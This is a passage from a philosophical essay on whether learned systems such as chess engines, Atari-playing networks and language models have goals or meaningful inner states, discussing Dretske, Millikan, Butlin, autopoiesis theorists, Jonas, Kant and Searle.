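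For Dretske, learning supplies what is missing. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets:

1. A certain state of the bird's visual system occurs when red pellets are in view.
2. The bird pecks at various things, finds that the pellets taste good, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state goes with red pellets. If the state had gone with pebbles, pecking would have brought no reward and the habit would not have formed.

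The visual state now has the function of indicating red pellets, and nobody assigned it that function. It came to control pecking because it indicated red pellets, so it fails at its function if a red bead later triggers it. This counts as a mistake because of the bird's own past, whereas a coin-tester's mistakes depend on what its owners want it to accept.

To show that such a meaning passes his test, Dretske separated what triggers behaviour from what explains why the system responds in that way. In the example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but the hardware and the program explain why moving the mouse shifts the cursor at all. A pellet likewise triggers a peck, and the bird's learning explains why the sight of a pellet leads to pecking rather than flight. A thermostat also has a history. As Ludwig (1993)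 points out in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, it turns on the heater rather than the washing machine because somebody wired it that way. But the link between the thermostat's state and the temperature mattered because a person knew about it, whereas the link between the bird's visual state and the pellets mattered because pecking brought food.

Ludwig thinks that meaning still comes too late to explain anything. On Dretske's account, the visual state came to cause pecking because it indicated pellets, and it represents pellets only once it causes pecking. Its representing pellets therefore can't explain why it came to cause pecking. Someone could reply that when we mention the meaning, we are referring to the earlier fact that the state indicated pellets. Ludwig answers that we might as well mention that fact directly.

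He is probably right that meaning, as Dretske defines it, is a product of learning and not a cause of it. But the comparison with machines requires only a weaker claim. The bird pecks partly because of a relation between the visual state and the pellets, and this relation affected the bird's behavior without depending on anyone's beliefs about the bird.

Ludwig also objects that beliefs have no fixed effect. A man who believes you have insulted him may hit you, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. A reward can link one state to one movement, but Ludwig doubts that it can give a state the flexible role of a belief. Neural networks are a partial answer to this objection. Training adjusts a network's connections together, so the effect of one pattern of activity depends on which others are present. In Leela's chess network, the information held at a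 square can favour a sacrifice in one position and a quiet move in another.

### The frog, the hill and the end of learning

Dretske's account is a form of teleosemantics, the family of theories on which a state's content depends on functions that selection or learning gave it. In Ruth Millikan's version, a signal's content depends on whatever uses the signal. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving in response helped their ancestors survive only when danger was near, so the splash means danger. For Millikan, the splash can mean this without being a reliable sign, as long as it went with danger often enough for the response to be worth having.

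It is hard to work out exactly what a state means on these theories. A frog shoots out its tongue at any small, dark, moving thing, and will swallow a lead pellet tossed past it. The state in its visual system might mean "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". Responding to the pellet is a mistake on the first two readings but not on the last. Evolution doesn't obviously favour any of them, because frogs caught food by responding to small, dark, moving things. Millikan chooses food, since catching anything else did the frog's ancestors no good. Her critics reply that catching an infected fly did them no good either, nor did catching a healthy one with a crow nearby, and they worry that her theory therefore makes the state mean "food that is not infected, with no crow about".

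Paul Pietroski illustrated the difficulty with imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation lets some of them see red, which they enjoy, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the red sunrise. This keeps them safe from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state that seeing red produces in the kimu represents a place without snorf, although they may never have seen a snorf and would walk up to a red flag in the middle of a pack of them. Pietroski thinks it obvious that the state represents red. Millikan accepts the consequence, arguing that what a state represents need not be what triggers it. For example, a tortoise can represent a plant as food even though it can't see that the plant is nutritious.

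Some philosophers think some indeterminacy is acceptable. Bergman, in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, compares it to vagueness, which is a real feature of words like "bald" and doesn't stop them from meaning something. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, thinks earlier theories fail to solve the problem and proposes a version of teleosemantics based on explanation to deal with it.

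Dretske had a different worry, about whether a state represents a distant thing or only a nearby signal of it. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them down towards water with little oxygen, where they thrive. The magnets could have the function of indicating such water or merely the direction of the local magnetic field. If someone holds a bar magnet above the bacteria and draws them up to their deaths, the magnets misrepresent only if their function is to indicate the water. Dretske suggested that a creature represents the distant thing if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then its state couldn't stand for any fixed list of nearby signals. Barry Loewer pointed out that a creature stops learning when it dies, so there is a complete list of signals that its state could stand for.

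Dretske allowed errors only after a state had acquired its function through learning, but Jerry Fodor saw no moment in an animal's life when learning ends. A trained network often does have such a moment, because engineers stop the training and freeze its parameters. That still leaves a problem for Dretske's account, because his definition of indication requires certainty during learning, and AlphaZero's estimates of who would win were frequently wrong throughout its training, which worked by correcting those errors. Millikan's looser requirement suits networks better, since a pattern only had to match something in the game often enough to improve play.

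Swampman is the hardest case for any theory based on history. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes it as the main reason the author's colleagues resist teleosemantics. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson. The duplicate talks just as Davidson does, but it has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so these theories imply that none of its states is about anything. Ludwig has a similar example. If you became convinced that you had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain your actions by your reasons for them.

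Butlin accepts that Swampman would not at first be an agent. Software makes this verdict easier to test against intuition. A copy of Leela's parameters on a new laptop poses no problem for teleosemantics, because the file descends from the trained one much as a heart descends from earlier hearts. But if a random number generator happened to write the same file, the two programs would play the same moves through the same computations. Teleosemantics implies that the patterns in one are about chess positions and those in the other are about nothing. That is hard to believe if aboutness is supposed to explain what a program does now, though easier to accept if a function only explains why a thing is there.

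### A hand-written engine and a self-taught one

A programmer who adds 0.1 to the score for each extra legal move does so because mobility tends to go with winning. The number is in the program because a person knew of this connection, so Dretske would say that people assigned its function. Even here the division isn't perfectly clean, because Stockfish's programmers set some of its old weights by automatic tuning, which kept the values that did well. The programmers chose which features to count, but the results of games helped determine how much each one counted.

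Nobody chooses the features that an engine learns through self-play. The look-ahead experiments found a pattern in Leela's network that matches the landing square of the third half-move and influences the first move. The natural explanation is that training preserved this influence because the pattern coincided with a move that mattered. Dretske's third condition requires this to be the reason. The experiments don't directly show that it is, but the influence would otherwise be a strange coincidence.

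The training history also resolves part of the worry about dance floors. Training selected for success in a game with the structure of chess, so a pattern that tracks a rook's landing square has the function of tracking a place in that structure, whatever the programmers call it. Training doesn't determine whether the pattern is about chess or another game with exactly the same structure, but chess pieces have no nature beyond the rules, so there may be little difference between the two.

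Dretske seems to have taken conflicting positions on such machines. He told Dennett that people could in principle build an artefact that acquired original intentionality, though not one that had it at the moment of creation. But Butlin notes that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, because what is artificial can't be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already written about networks that learn. AlphaZero is clearly both artificial and a product of learning, since its designers built the program and it then learned to play.

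### Reward and correct answers

Butlin thinks a system can learn and have a function, as a heart does, without having a goal. His example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. After each picture, its training compared the network's answer with the correct label and adjusted the parameters. Some pattern inside it came to correlate with pandas, and training let this pattern produce the answer "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, and if learning were all that mattered, it would be as much an agent as the bird.

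AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback is the right answer and the next picture doesn't depend on the system's answer to the last one. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward, and the system's action affects the situation it faces next. The system can therefore learn to take an action that brings no immediate reward because it makes a later reward possible.

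One example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games with the score as its reward. It keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow from each action. After every action it moves this estimate towards the target by a fraction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the old estimate for taking action a in situation s, R is the reward just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. γ sets the weight given to later rewards.

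Take a toy game in which the player can pick up a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or go through a door, which earns nothing. Behind the door is a chest worth 10. Let γ be 1, start every estimate at 0, and move each estimate by half the error:

| After | Estimate for the door | Estimate for the chest |
|---|---|---|
| First trip | 0 | 5 |
| Second trip | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Third trip | 5 | 8.75 |

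On the first trip, the door's estimate doesn't rise, because nothing behind it has a positive estimate yet. By the second trip, the chest has an estimate of 5, and half of that is added to the door's estimate. The door's estimate is now higher than the coin's, which can never exceed 1. The system goes through the door because doing so leads to the chest, although no reward ever followed the door directly.

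Butlin makes this the mark of an agent. An agent's outputs must result from a learning process that is sensitive to how its outputs change its later inputs and that works to increase a certain kind of feedback over a whole series of interactions. He applies the definition to a range of systems:

| System | Agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | No | Its answers don't affect its next input |
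| Robot programmed to cross one maze | No | It has learned nothing |
| Planner whose programmer supplied its model of the world | No | It has learned nothing |
| Program that learns which slot machine pays best | Generally no | Its choices don't change the situation |
| Atari player trained by reward | Yes | It learned to act for later rewards |
| The same player after its training stops | Yes | That learning still explains its moves |
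| Network trained to copy the Atari player | No | Its training took no account of consequences |

A classical chess engine is close to the planner in the table, since programmers gave it both the rules and a way to evaluate positions. AlphaZero also received the rules, but it learned to evaluate positions from games shaped by its own moves. Its network was trained much as in supervised learning, to match targets for the move and the result. But those targets came from the program's own searches and games, so the consequences of its moves affected what it learned.

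Dickinson's test for rats gives nearly the opposite verdicts. The classical engine passes it, and a network that plays without searching fails. Butlin asks which systems we can judge by a standard of success that comes from their own history. He says he isn't trying to capture the difference between goal-directed behaviour and habit, or what it is to have a goal in mind. A self-taught engine that also searches does well on both Dickinson's test and Butlin's.

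Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further and thinks that systems that search ahead using a model of their environment may reasonably count as acting for reasons. R-Max, a program he discusses in the earlier paper, illustrates this. It learns one table of where each action leads and another of what each situation is worth, then works out the consequences of its options several steps ahead and takes the action that begins the best sequence. What it has learned about the world and about reward combine to produce the choice, much as a belief and a desire do.

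The copying network is the most doubtful entry in the table. It could make every move the original makes, and it might even develop the same internal look-ahead. Butlin answers that the value of the moves explains the copy's behaviour only through the training data. This is true, but a person can learn a skill by imitation and then use it for a purpose. If the copy turned out to compare future positions and choose between them, its lack of the right history would seem a weak reason to deny that it had a goal.

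### Whose reward it is

AlphaZero's designers chose to count a win as +1, and the people who trained DQN chose to reward it with the score. A natural objection is that the goals are therefore theirs. A more exact version of this objection applies to meaning. Teleosemantics is supposed to explain how aboutness arises from things that have none, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the selection behind a function must not itself depend on anybody's intentions. Training does depend on the engineers' intentions, so any meaning it gave a machine might only derive from them.

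One reply, which Dennett's coin-tester illustrates, is that selection still counts as selection when someone does the choosing. This shows that the machine has a function, but not that the function is its own, because a coin-tester is the kind of device whose meaning people assign.

A better reply is that the engineers choose the reward, and a mechanical procedure then determines which internal patterns survive. A breeder who wants fast horses and keeps the winners will also get horses with large hearts, perhaps without knowing that hearts affect speed. The large hearts still have a function, and the breeder can be mistaken about what it is. AlphaZero's designers are in the same position with its internal patterns. Researchers had to discover what the patterns correlated with, and could be wrong. So the patterns' meaning, if they have any, doesn't come from what the designers took them to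 mean.

The goal itself is harder to settle, because the designers chose winning. But a goal can come from outside and still be one's own, as with the daughter who wants to win and whose parents wanted a chess champion. Butlin observes that every real form of learning originates in either evolution or design. Engineers have intentions and evolution has none, which may still matter, but this difference bears more on whether aboutness could first arise in the engine than on whose goal the engine pursues today. If everyone at DeepMind started hoping that AlphaZero would lose, the trained program would still play to win, whereas what counted as an error by the coin-tester changed as soon as its new owners wanted something else from it.

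Dennett argues against Dretske that if learning can give a state a function, natural selection can do the same for states that an animal is born with. If he is right, learning within one lifetime isn't special, because any process can give states functions if it keeps them because of their relation to the world and doesn't need anyone to interpret them.

### What a language model's states are about

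A language model is a harder test than a chess engine, because its words are supposed to be about all kinds of things. In the main phase of training, the model receives the beginning of a text and gives a probability to each possible next word. Training then adjusts its parameters to make the word that came next in the text more probable. Butlin considers this very similar to supervised learning, because the feedback is the correct answer and the model's predictions don't affect what text it receives next. He therefore concludes that a model with only this training is not an agent, even though people later use it to write long passages in which each word becomes part of the next input.

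The models behind chatbots usually go through a further phase, in which people or other AI systems rate their answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. When this phase uses reinforcement learning on whole answers, it can reinforce an early word for making a good ending possible. That seems to be the kind of training that Butlin's definition requires. He doesn't draw this conclusion about chatbots, but he does say that a model would be acting for the sake of later results if it could predict a user's replies, evaluate where the conversation might go and choose its words accordingly.

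In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein treat what language models represent and whether they act on goals as separate questions. They collect five conditions from existing theories of representation. A state must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in sensible reasoning, share a structure with what it represents, and come from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five, with training as the process of selection.

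Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it usually produced legal moves. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with a 1.7 per cent error rate. Keeping track of the board helps to predict the next move, so on a teleosemantic view the activation patterns plausibly have the function of tracking the board.

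Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about goals. They hold that beliefs and desires require stable dispositions to act, and that the test for a chatbot is whether its outputs are consistent enough that a goal best explains them. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive.

Othello is an easier case because the list of moves completely determines the board. Ordinary text raises the frog's problem again. Suppose a pattern inside a model corresponds both to the fact that Paris is in France and to the way people write about Paris. In the main phase of training, only the writing affected the outcome. If every book had placed Paris in Spain, the model would have done best by following the books. This gives some reason to say that the pattern is about text.

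Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), argue that at least some models get past this stage. They hold that connecting a model's internal lists of numbers to things in the world takes the right causal and historical relations, not a body or a camera. In their view, training on human feedback can help to supply these relations. If people reward a model for true answers, a pattern that tracks where Paris is will survive because of where Paris is, and not only because of what people have written. How far this goes depends on the raters, since those who reward answers that merely sound right will select for patterns that track what sounds right, much as the kimu's taste for red could lead them to a red flag among the snorf.

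### Whether its sentences mean anything

Even if a model's inner states were about nothing, its sentences might still have meaning, as a page in a book does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny this. Their argument has two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if someone has certain intentions and other attitudes that determine it.
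2. Language models have no such attitudes.

They support the first premise with sentences that can be read in more than one way. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everybody else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would say that Sita has said something false, so her word meant the animal, because that is what she intended. Similarly, in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could have been wearing the glasses, and they could have belonged to either. If a speaker's intention determines what an ambiguous sentence means and a model has no intentions, then nothing determines the meaning when a model produces the sentence.

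These examples show that a speaker's intention can determine which of a sentence's possible meanings applies, but not that every sentence needs an intention to have any meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore add a general argument. Sounds and marks have meaning only through conventions, and the same mark can fall under several conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. They think only a speaker's intention can determine which variety of English is in use.

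In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald imagine a page about Shakespeare that blows into a faulty photocopier, which then prints copies by accident. Although nobody intended anything by the copies, the name on each one still refers to Shakespeare, because a chain of causes leads back to an author who used it to refer to him. Lederman and Mahowald call such meaning derivative and ask whether everything a language model writes could have meaning of this kind.

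The difficulty is that models write sentences nobody has written before. A program that picked single words from a library at random could produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by luck. Each word would have a meaning, but the whole would have no more meaning than a sentence the wind had traced in sand. A program that replaces the name in an existing sentence with another might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is new and false but still meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the form that held the original together. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models similarly preserve whatever makes human text intelligible.

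Jumbly Grindrod reaches a similar result in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), drawing partly on Millikan. Grindrod argues that we should test a model's words against theories of what words mean, not theories of what thoughts are about. On Millikan's theory, words have functions because people kept using them for what they achieved. A model that produces a word draws on this practice, so the word can be meaningful even if the model has no thoughts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that Sita can pass on an overheard remark about a bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant, and that the speaker's intention then fixes the meaning of her report. They think such cases are rare among people and don't accept that reliance on others could replace a model's missing intentions. But such reliance could be normal for a system that learned all its words from people's writing.

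Lederman and Mahowald themselves argue that derivative meaning has trouble accounting for new names. Suppose a model designs three imaginary machines, calls one the "Tervolin", and uses that name correctly for the rest of the conversation. The name appears to refer to the new design, yet no earlier text used it that way, so the model can't have copied the reference from anyone. An easy explanation would be that the model intended to name the design. Lederman and Mahowald note that interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if these explain its behaviour well, can simply accept this explanation. They add that such intentions needn't involve consciousness or any particular part inside the model.

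The example of a digital camera weakens the case. The camera labels each new picture with a number that no earlier picture has had, and the label refers to that picture, though nobody supposes that the camera intended anything. It applies a naming convention that its makers set up. A model might likewise apply the human practice of naming, which it learned from many examples, to something that no human has named. So a new reference shows that a model does more than copy old ones, but doesn't by itself show that the model intends anything.

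The second premise of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument rests partly on the claim that a model trained only on text has no information about the things that words refer to. Othello-GPT is evidence against this claim, because it gained information about a board from lists of moves without ever receiving the board itself. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also appeal more generally to how models learn and process text, and Keshet (2026) supports them on this in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. A model computes a probability for each possible next word, and a random draw picks one. Keshet argues that randomness is not authorship, and that a model that generates several lines of reasoning and keeps the most consistent one is still only selecting by statistics. He concludes that a model's aboutness derives from its users.

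Keshet is right that a random draw isn't a choice. But the draw is only the last step, and it doesn't explain why some words were more likely than others. A chess program that tossed a coin between two equally good moves would still be directed at winning. Keshet's description of training as learning to predict the next word also leaves out the later phase, in which rewards depend on what an answer achieves. Describing a model "as if" it had goals or memory may be useful, but Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recommend asking separately for each capacity, such as intentionality or understanding, whether the description supports a stronger claim.

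When a model processes the word "bat", its layers update the word's list of numbers with information from the words before it, so the list after a sentence about caves can differ from the list after a sentence about cricket. If that difference also leads the model to write about wings in one case and wickets in the other, something inside it fixes which kind of bat the rest of the passage is about, as Sita's intention does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that an intention to communicate also involves wanting a listener to understand. Training on human ratings does favour answers that people understand, so being understood might be one of a model's goals in Butlin's sense. But if wanting to be understood requires some idea of a listener who might not understand, having that goal is still less than what Sita has.

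## Whether purposes of one's own require life or consciousness

Training may have given a chess engine a goal, and perhaps some inner states whose meaning nobody assigned, but the engine is no worse off after losing a game than after winning one. In his 1979 essay *Understanding Natural Language*, Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He thought that only someone who cares who they are and how their life goes can understand a story about guilt, folly or self-respect.

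A computer might not care what happens because it has nothing to lose, unlike an animal that will starve if it finds no food, or because it feels nothing. Some philosophers think that only living things have real purposes. Others think that only conscious beings have thoughts that are really about things, and so real desires. If either group is right, better search and more training won't make a game-playing program want to win unless they also make it alive or conscious.

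### Kant's tree

Kant argued in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790) that organisms differ from machines in how their parts depend on one another. He called an organism a "natural purpose", which he defined as a thing that is "both cause and effect of itself" (quoted in Weber and Varela, *Life after Kant*, 2002). His example was a tree, which produces other trees, grows by making more of its own material from what it absorbs, and has leaves that feed the branches holding them up. In a watch, one wheel moves another but doesn't make it, and a broken watch can't mend itself. The wheels are there for the sake of the whole only because a watchmaker put them there.

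Kant thought that human beings can't make sense of organisms without the idea of purpose, and that no Newton would ever explain a blade of grass by mechanical laws alone, but he didn't conclude that trees really have purposes. *The Inexplicability of Kant's Naturzweck* argues that, for Kant, we can't know judgments about purposes in living things to be true, and may use them only to guide the search for mechanisms. Weber and Varela think Kant came closer than this to accepting purposes as real, especially in his last notes, where he based our knowledge of forces on our experience of moving our bodies.

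### Jonas and the torpedo

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, thought that organisms have purposes. In a 1953 essay, he criticized the cybernetic account of goals, on which a homing torpedo is purposeful because feedback corrects its course. He argued that the torpedo carries out a purpose without having one of its own. An animal also uses its senses to guide its movements, but it does so because it needs something, whereas the torpedo doesn't need the ships it targets.

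Jonas traced need to metabolism. An organism stays the same individual only by continually exchanging its matter. Unlike a stone, it must keep acting to exist. According to Weber and Varela, this is why Jonas thought a living thing could never be fully described in terms of regulation.

He also argued that purposes exist outside human minds, and *Projection or encounter?* (Hverven and Netland, 2021) reconstructs several of his arguments. One is that natural science left purposes out as a matter of method, so it never discovered that there are none. Another is that anyone who denies that purposes are real contradicts themselves, presumably because denying something is itself a purposeful act. A third is that, since humans evolved from other animals, it would be strange if purpose had begun with us.

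The charge of self-contradiction shows at most that people have purposes. The argument from evolution is better, because it gives a reason to expect simpler purposes in other animals. But it doesn't establish whether even bacteria have purposes, and it doesn't count against machines, because the fact that human purposes evolved doesn't mean that all purposes must.

### A system that has to keep making itself

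In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described the organisation of a living cell without mentioning purposes. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if it is a network of processes whose products keep the network going and mark it off as a distinct unit. For example, a cell's chemistry builds its membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals together so the reactions can continue.

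Varela later argued that such a system has a point of view. On this view, a sugar molecule becomes food when a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to stay alive. Weber and Varela distinguish an organism's environment, which is the physical influences on it, from its world, which is how those influences matter to its survival. Evan Thompson developed this view in *Mind in Life* (2007).

In 2005, the philosopher and roboticist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that self-production alone doesn't explain how things can go better or worse for a cell that is still alive. A cell is either producing itself or it isn't, so self-production only separates the living from the dead. Di Paolo added that the system must also be adaptive, meaning that it can detect when it is nearing the limits of what it can survive and act to move away from them. A falling temperature can then be bad for an organism long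 before it is fatal.

Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio put the same idea in terms of constraints. A constraint channels a process without being used up by it, as an enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, explain that an organism's constraints steer the underlying processes so as to preserve the whole set of constraints. Each constraint depends on at least one other and helps to produce at least one other. A candle flame also keeps itself burning, but it doesn't make its own wick or wax. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* argues that this closed pattern of dependence lets mechanism and purpose belong to one network of causes, whereas Kant had found them in conflict.

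On this view, a heart's function is to pump because pumping helps maintain the body that maintains the heart. This differs from the account that traces the function to the heart's ancestors. The lightning-made duplicate of Donald Davidson has no ancestors, but its heart would have a function as soon as it began keeping the rest of the body alive.

### The conditions of agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), use these ideas to set three conditions for being an agent. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be an active source of its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions by its own norms. Some researchers, including Abel and colleagues, list four conditions because they separate having a goal from adapting one's behaviour to reach it.

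The requirement that an agent be active is harder to state than it looks. A gliding bird acts, although the wind supplies most of the energy. Somebody who dives off a cliff acts and somebody who falls off it doesn't, although their bodies move in almost the same way on the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest these equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is one of the conditions in Q

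S and E are the states of the agent and the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. Agent and environment play the same role in the first two equations. In the third, the agent changes one of the conditions over some period T. The diver moves her legs to go from standing on rock to falling freely, and gravity causes the rest of her motion. The authors admit that a modeller often has some choice about whether to count something as a condition or as part of the state.

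The first three rows below come from their table of examples. The last row applies their conditions to a chess engine, which they don't discuss.

| System | Marks itself off | Active source | Norm of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chess engine | No | In part | No |

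The engine's moves change the situation it faces, so it partly meets the condition of being active. But it doesn't mark itself off from its surroundings. Its search needs the evaluation function but doesn't keep that function in existence, since the file would stay unchanged on a disk for years if nobody ran it. The engine also has no norm of its own, because no result on the board affects whether it continues. It adapts its moves very well, but to a standard that comes from outside it. Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that a system that only optimises an externally fixed function is not a model of agency. That excludes AlphaZero, whose designers fixed the value of a win.

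Abel and colleagues object that anyone can draw an agent's boundary in several places. Barandiaran and colleagues have a partial answer. If an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. They think a living cell avoids this regress because the processes that depend on one another form a unit whether or not anybody is watching. A biologist still has to decide how much dependence is enough, but once she has, she can't put the boundary wherever she likes.

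### Whether an algorithm can tell what matters

Jaeger and colleagues make a stronger claim, that organisms' agency isn't computational at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism lives in a "large world", in which there is no complete list of the features that might matter.
2. Before it can solve a problem by rules, it has to pick out the features that are relevant.
3. An algorithm works in a "small world", whose possible states and operations somebody has already defined.
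4. An algorithm for picking out the relevant features would need a defined set of features to choose from, so the same problem would arise again.
5. Organisms do pick out what is relevant, so what they do can't be wholly algorithmic.

Relevance also depends on the organism. A paramecium is so small that water is like thick syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. A porpoise hardly notices the water's thickness but has to deal with its flow. Jaeger and colleagues add that nothing can be relevant to a system unless something is good or bad for it, so the problem of determining what is relevant never arises for algorithms.

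The rules of chess define every legal move, but AlphaZero still had to learn for itself which moves were worth examining. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that programmers set the frame within which it learned. But a bacterium doesn't choose its frame either. It inherits receptors that respond to some chemicals and not to others. The regress of choices stops there because the receptors respond selectively without the bacterium first choosing what they respond to, and a program can stop it in the same way.

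They also compare their conclusion with Gödel's theorem that any sufficiently powerful consistent formal system leaves some truths unproved. But organisms can't always tell what is relevant either (a frog will swallow a lead pellet), so the comparison doesn't help. Even if no algorithm could pick out what matters in every possible situation, that wouldn't show that organisms do something no algorithm could do. The claim that nothing is good or bad for an engine is more promising, and it would stand even if a computer could imitate every choice an organism makes.

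### From staying alive to having a purpose

Sugar keeps a bacterium alive as a matter of chemistry, but saying that the bacterium is supposed to stay alive seems to be a further claim. *Living systems* makes this objection, arguing that the interactions between organism and environment don't justify talk of purposes. It points out that autopoietic theory itself treats life as a natural phenomenon like any other, without goals.

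Weber and Varela, following Jonas, reply that we have to understand life partly from the inside. We know our own wish to go on living, and can recognise the same striving in other organisms. They conclude that even the simplest living things are subjects with a perspective. This could mean that bacteria have experiences, a claim that needs far more evidence than their chemistry provides. It could also mean only that some things sustain a bacterium and others destroy it, which Kant could accept while still saying that we merely judge the bacterium as if it had a purpose.

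These readings differ somewhat, because a living thing may have a good of its own without feeling anything, as Bedau's plant does. Saying that it has a good of its own is a weaker claim than saying that it cares.

### Robots that repair themselves

Suppose a chess computer uses a robot arm to replace its worn parts and prize money to pay for its electricity. If it loses too many games, the power goes off, so something now seems to depend on winning.

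Someone who ties purpose to life can answer that the computer only risks being switched off. Its chips would last for years without power, and factories make its spare parts. That is true of present robots, but engineers might build a machine whose parts decayed within days and that had to remake them all from raw materials. Barandiaran and colleagues could accept such a machine as an agent, since they hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Jaeger and colleagues say that nothing outside the living world has this kind of organisation, but they are describing what exists now, and anyone impressed by the new machine could call it alive.

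It is less clear why decay should matter so much. If engineers found better materials and the parts lasted ten thousand years, the machine would behave just as it did before, yet on this view it would have less at stake and perhaps less of a purpose. The Greek gods were immortal, but stories about their ambitions and grudges still make sense. Jonas called mortality the narrow door through which value entered the universe. He may well be right about how purposes began on earth, but it wouldn't follow that anything with a purpose must be mortal.

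### Aims that work against survival

People also have purposes that endanger them. A prisoner goes on hunger strike, and a chess player ruins her health by studying through the night. If all norms came from the need to stay alive, these aims would be malfunctions.

Jonas didn't think mere survival was the point of life. If it were, he argued, life should never have started, and we should ask what is surviving as well as for how long. Barandiaran and colleagues develop this idea by arguing that bodies aren't the only things that can maintain themselves. A habit, a way of behaving or a social identity can also be a pattern that lasts only while somebody keeps it up. So the prisoner may be starving her body to maintain her identity as someone who doesn't give in.

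This makes sense of the hunger strike, but it includes too much. Each cigarette feeds the craving for the next, so smoking is a habit that maintains itself, and a smoker may want nothing more than to be rid of it. We can't say which pattern expresses her own purpose without some fact about what she wants, which the account was supposed to explain. Counting habits also makes it harder to exclude machines. AlphaZero's self-play, for instance, may strengthen a preference its network already has. Barandiaran and colleagues would want the system to regulate such a pattern when something threatened it. They see such self-maintaining behaviour as a largely unexplored route to artificial agents.

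### A bacterium and a star

An organism's need to stay alive best explains how things near it can be good or bad for it. It is much harder to use that need to explain thoughts about a star in Andromeda, a dead orator or a checkmate that never happens. It is doubtful whether even the bacterium's behaviour is about the sugar. An observer sees it swim through space towards a richer supply, but Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the bacterium registers only a signal that rises and falls over time, not where the sugar is.

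They suggest that a richer world develops in stages. Honeybees may find their way back to the hive by restoring a remembered sequence of views. Other animals use distances and directions, and people can think about space in the abstract. This history is plausible, but it relies on memory and maps, which a machine that doesn't metabolise could also have. Life may explain why an organism wants anything without explaining how one of its states can be about something far away.

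### Searle's connection principle

Searle looked to consciousness for what makes a state about something. As Jafarov notes, he regarded mental states as biological features of the brain. But a brain contains a great deal that isn't mental, and Searle needed a way to tell the difference. His paper of 1990 on consciousness and cognitive science proposed the connection principle, on which an unconscious state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. The argument can be set out like this:

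1. A belief or desire presents its object under some aspect. A man can want water without wanting H₂O if he knows no chemistry, although they are the same stuff.
2. Facts about his behaviour and his neurons, described without mentioning his mind, don't settle which aspect it is.
3. While a belief is unconscious, nothing of it exists except the state of his neurons.
4. So an unconscious state can have an aspect only because it is able to cause a conscious thought that has one.

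Searle argued that an unconscious state of the brain is mental only if it could become a conscious thought. When he wasn't thinking about the Eiffel Tower, he still believed that it was in Paris. That belief was mental, but the fatty coating on his nerve fibres, which was also unconscious, was not, because it could never become a conscious thought. He compared an unconscious belief to a bottle of bleach, which has the power to whiten cloth even while it sits on a shelf. Repression or brain damage might stop a belief from becoming conscious, but it would still be a belief.

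By contrast, when a person's head turns, a reflex moves the eyes the other way and keeps the image steady. Nobody could ever become conscious of following a rule for this, so Searle concluded that the brain doesn't follow one unconsciously either, and that the rule is only a way of describing the reflex. If nothing in a chess engine could become conscious, he would say that its aim of giving mate is also only a way of describing what it does.

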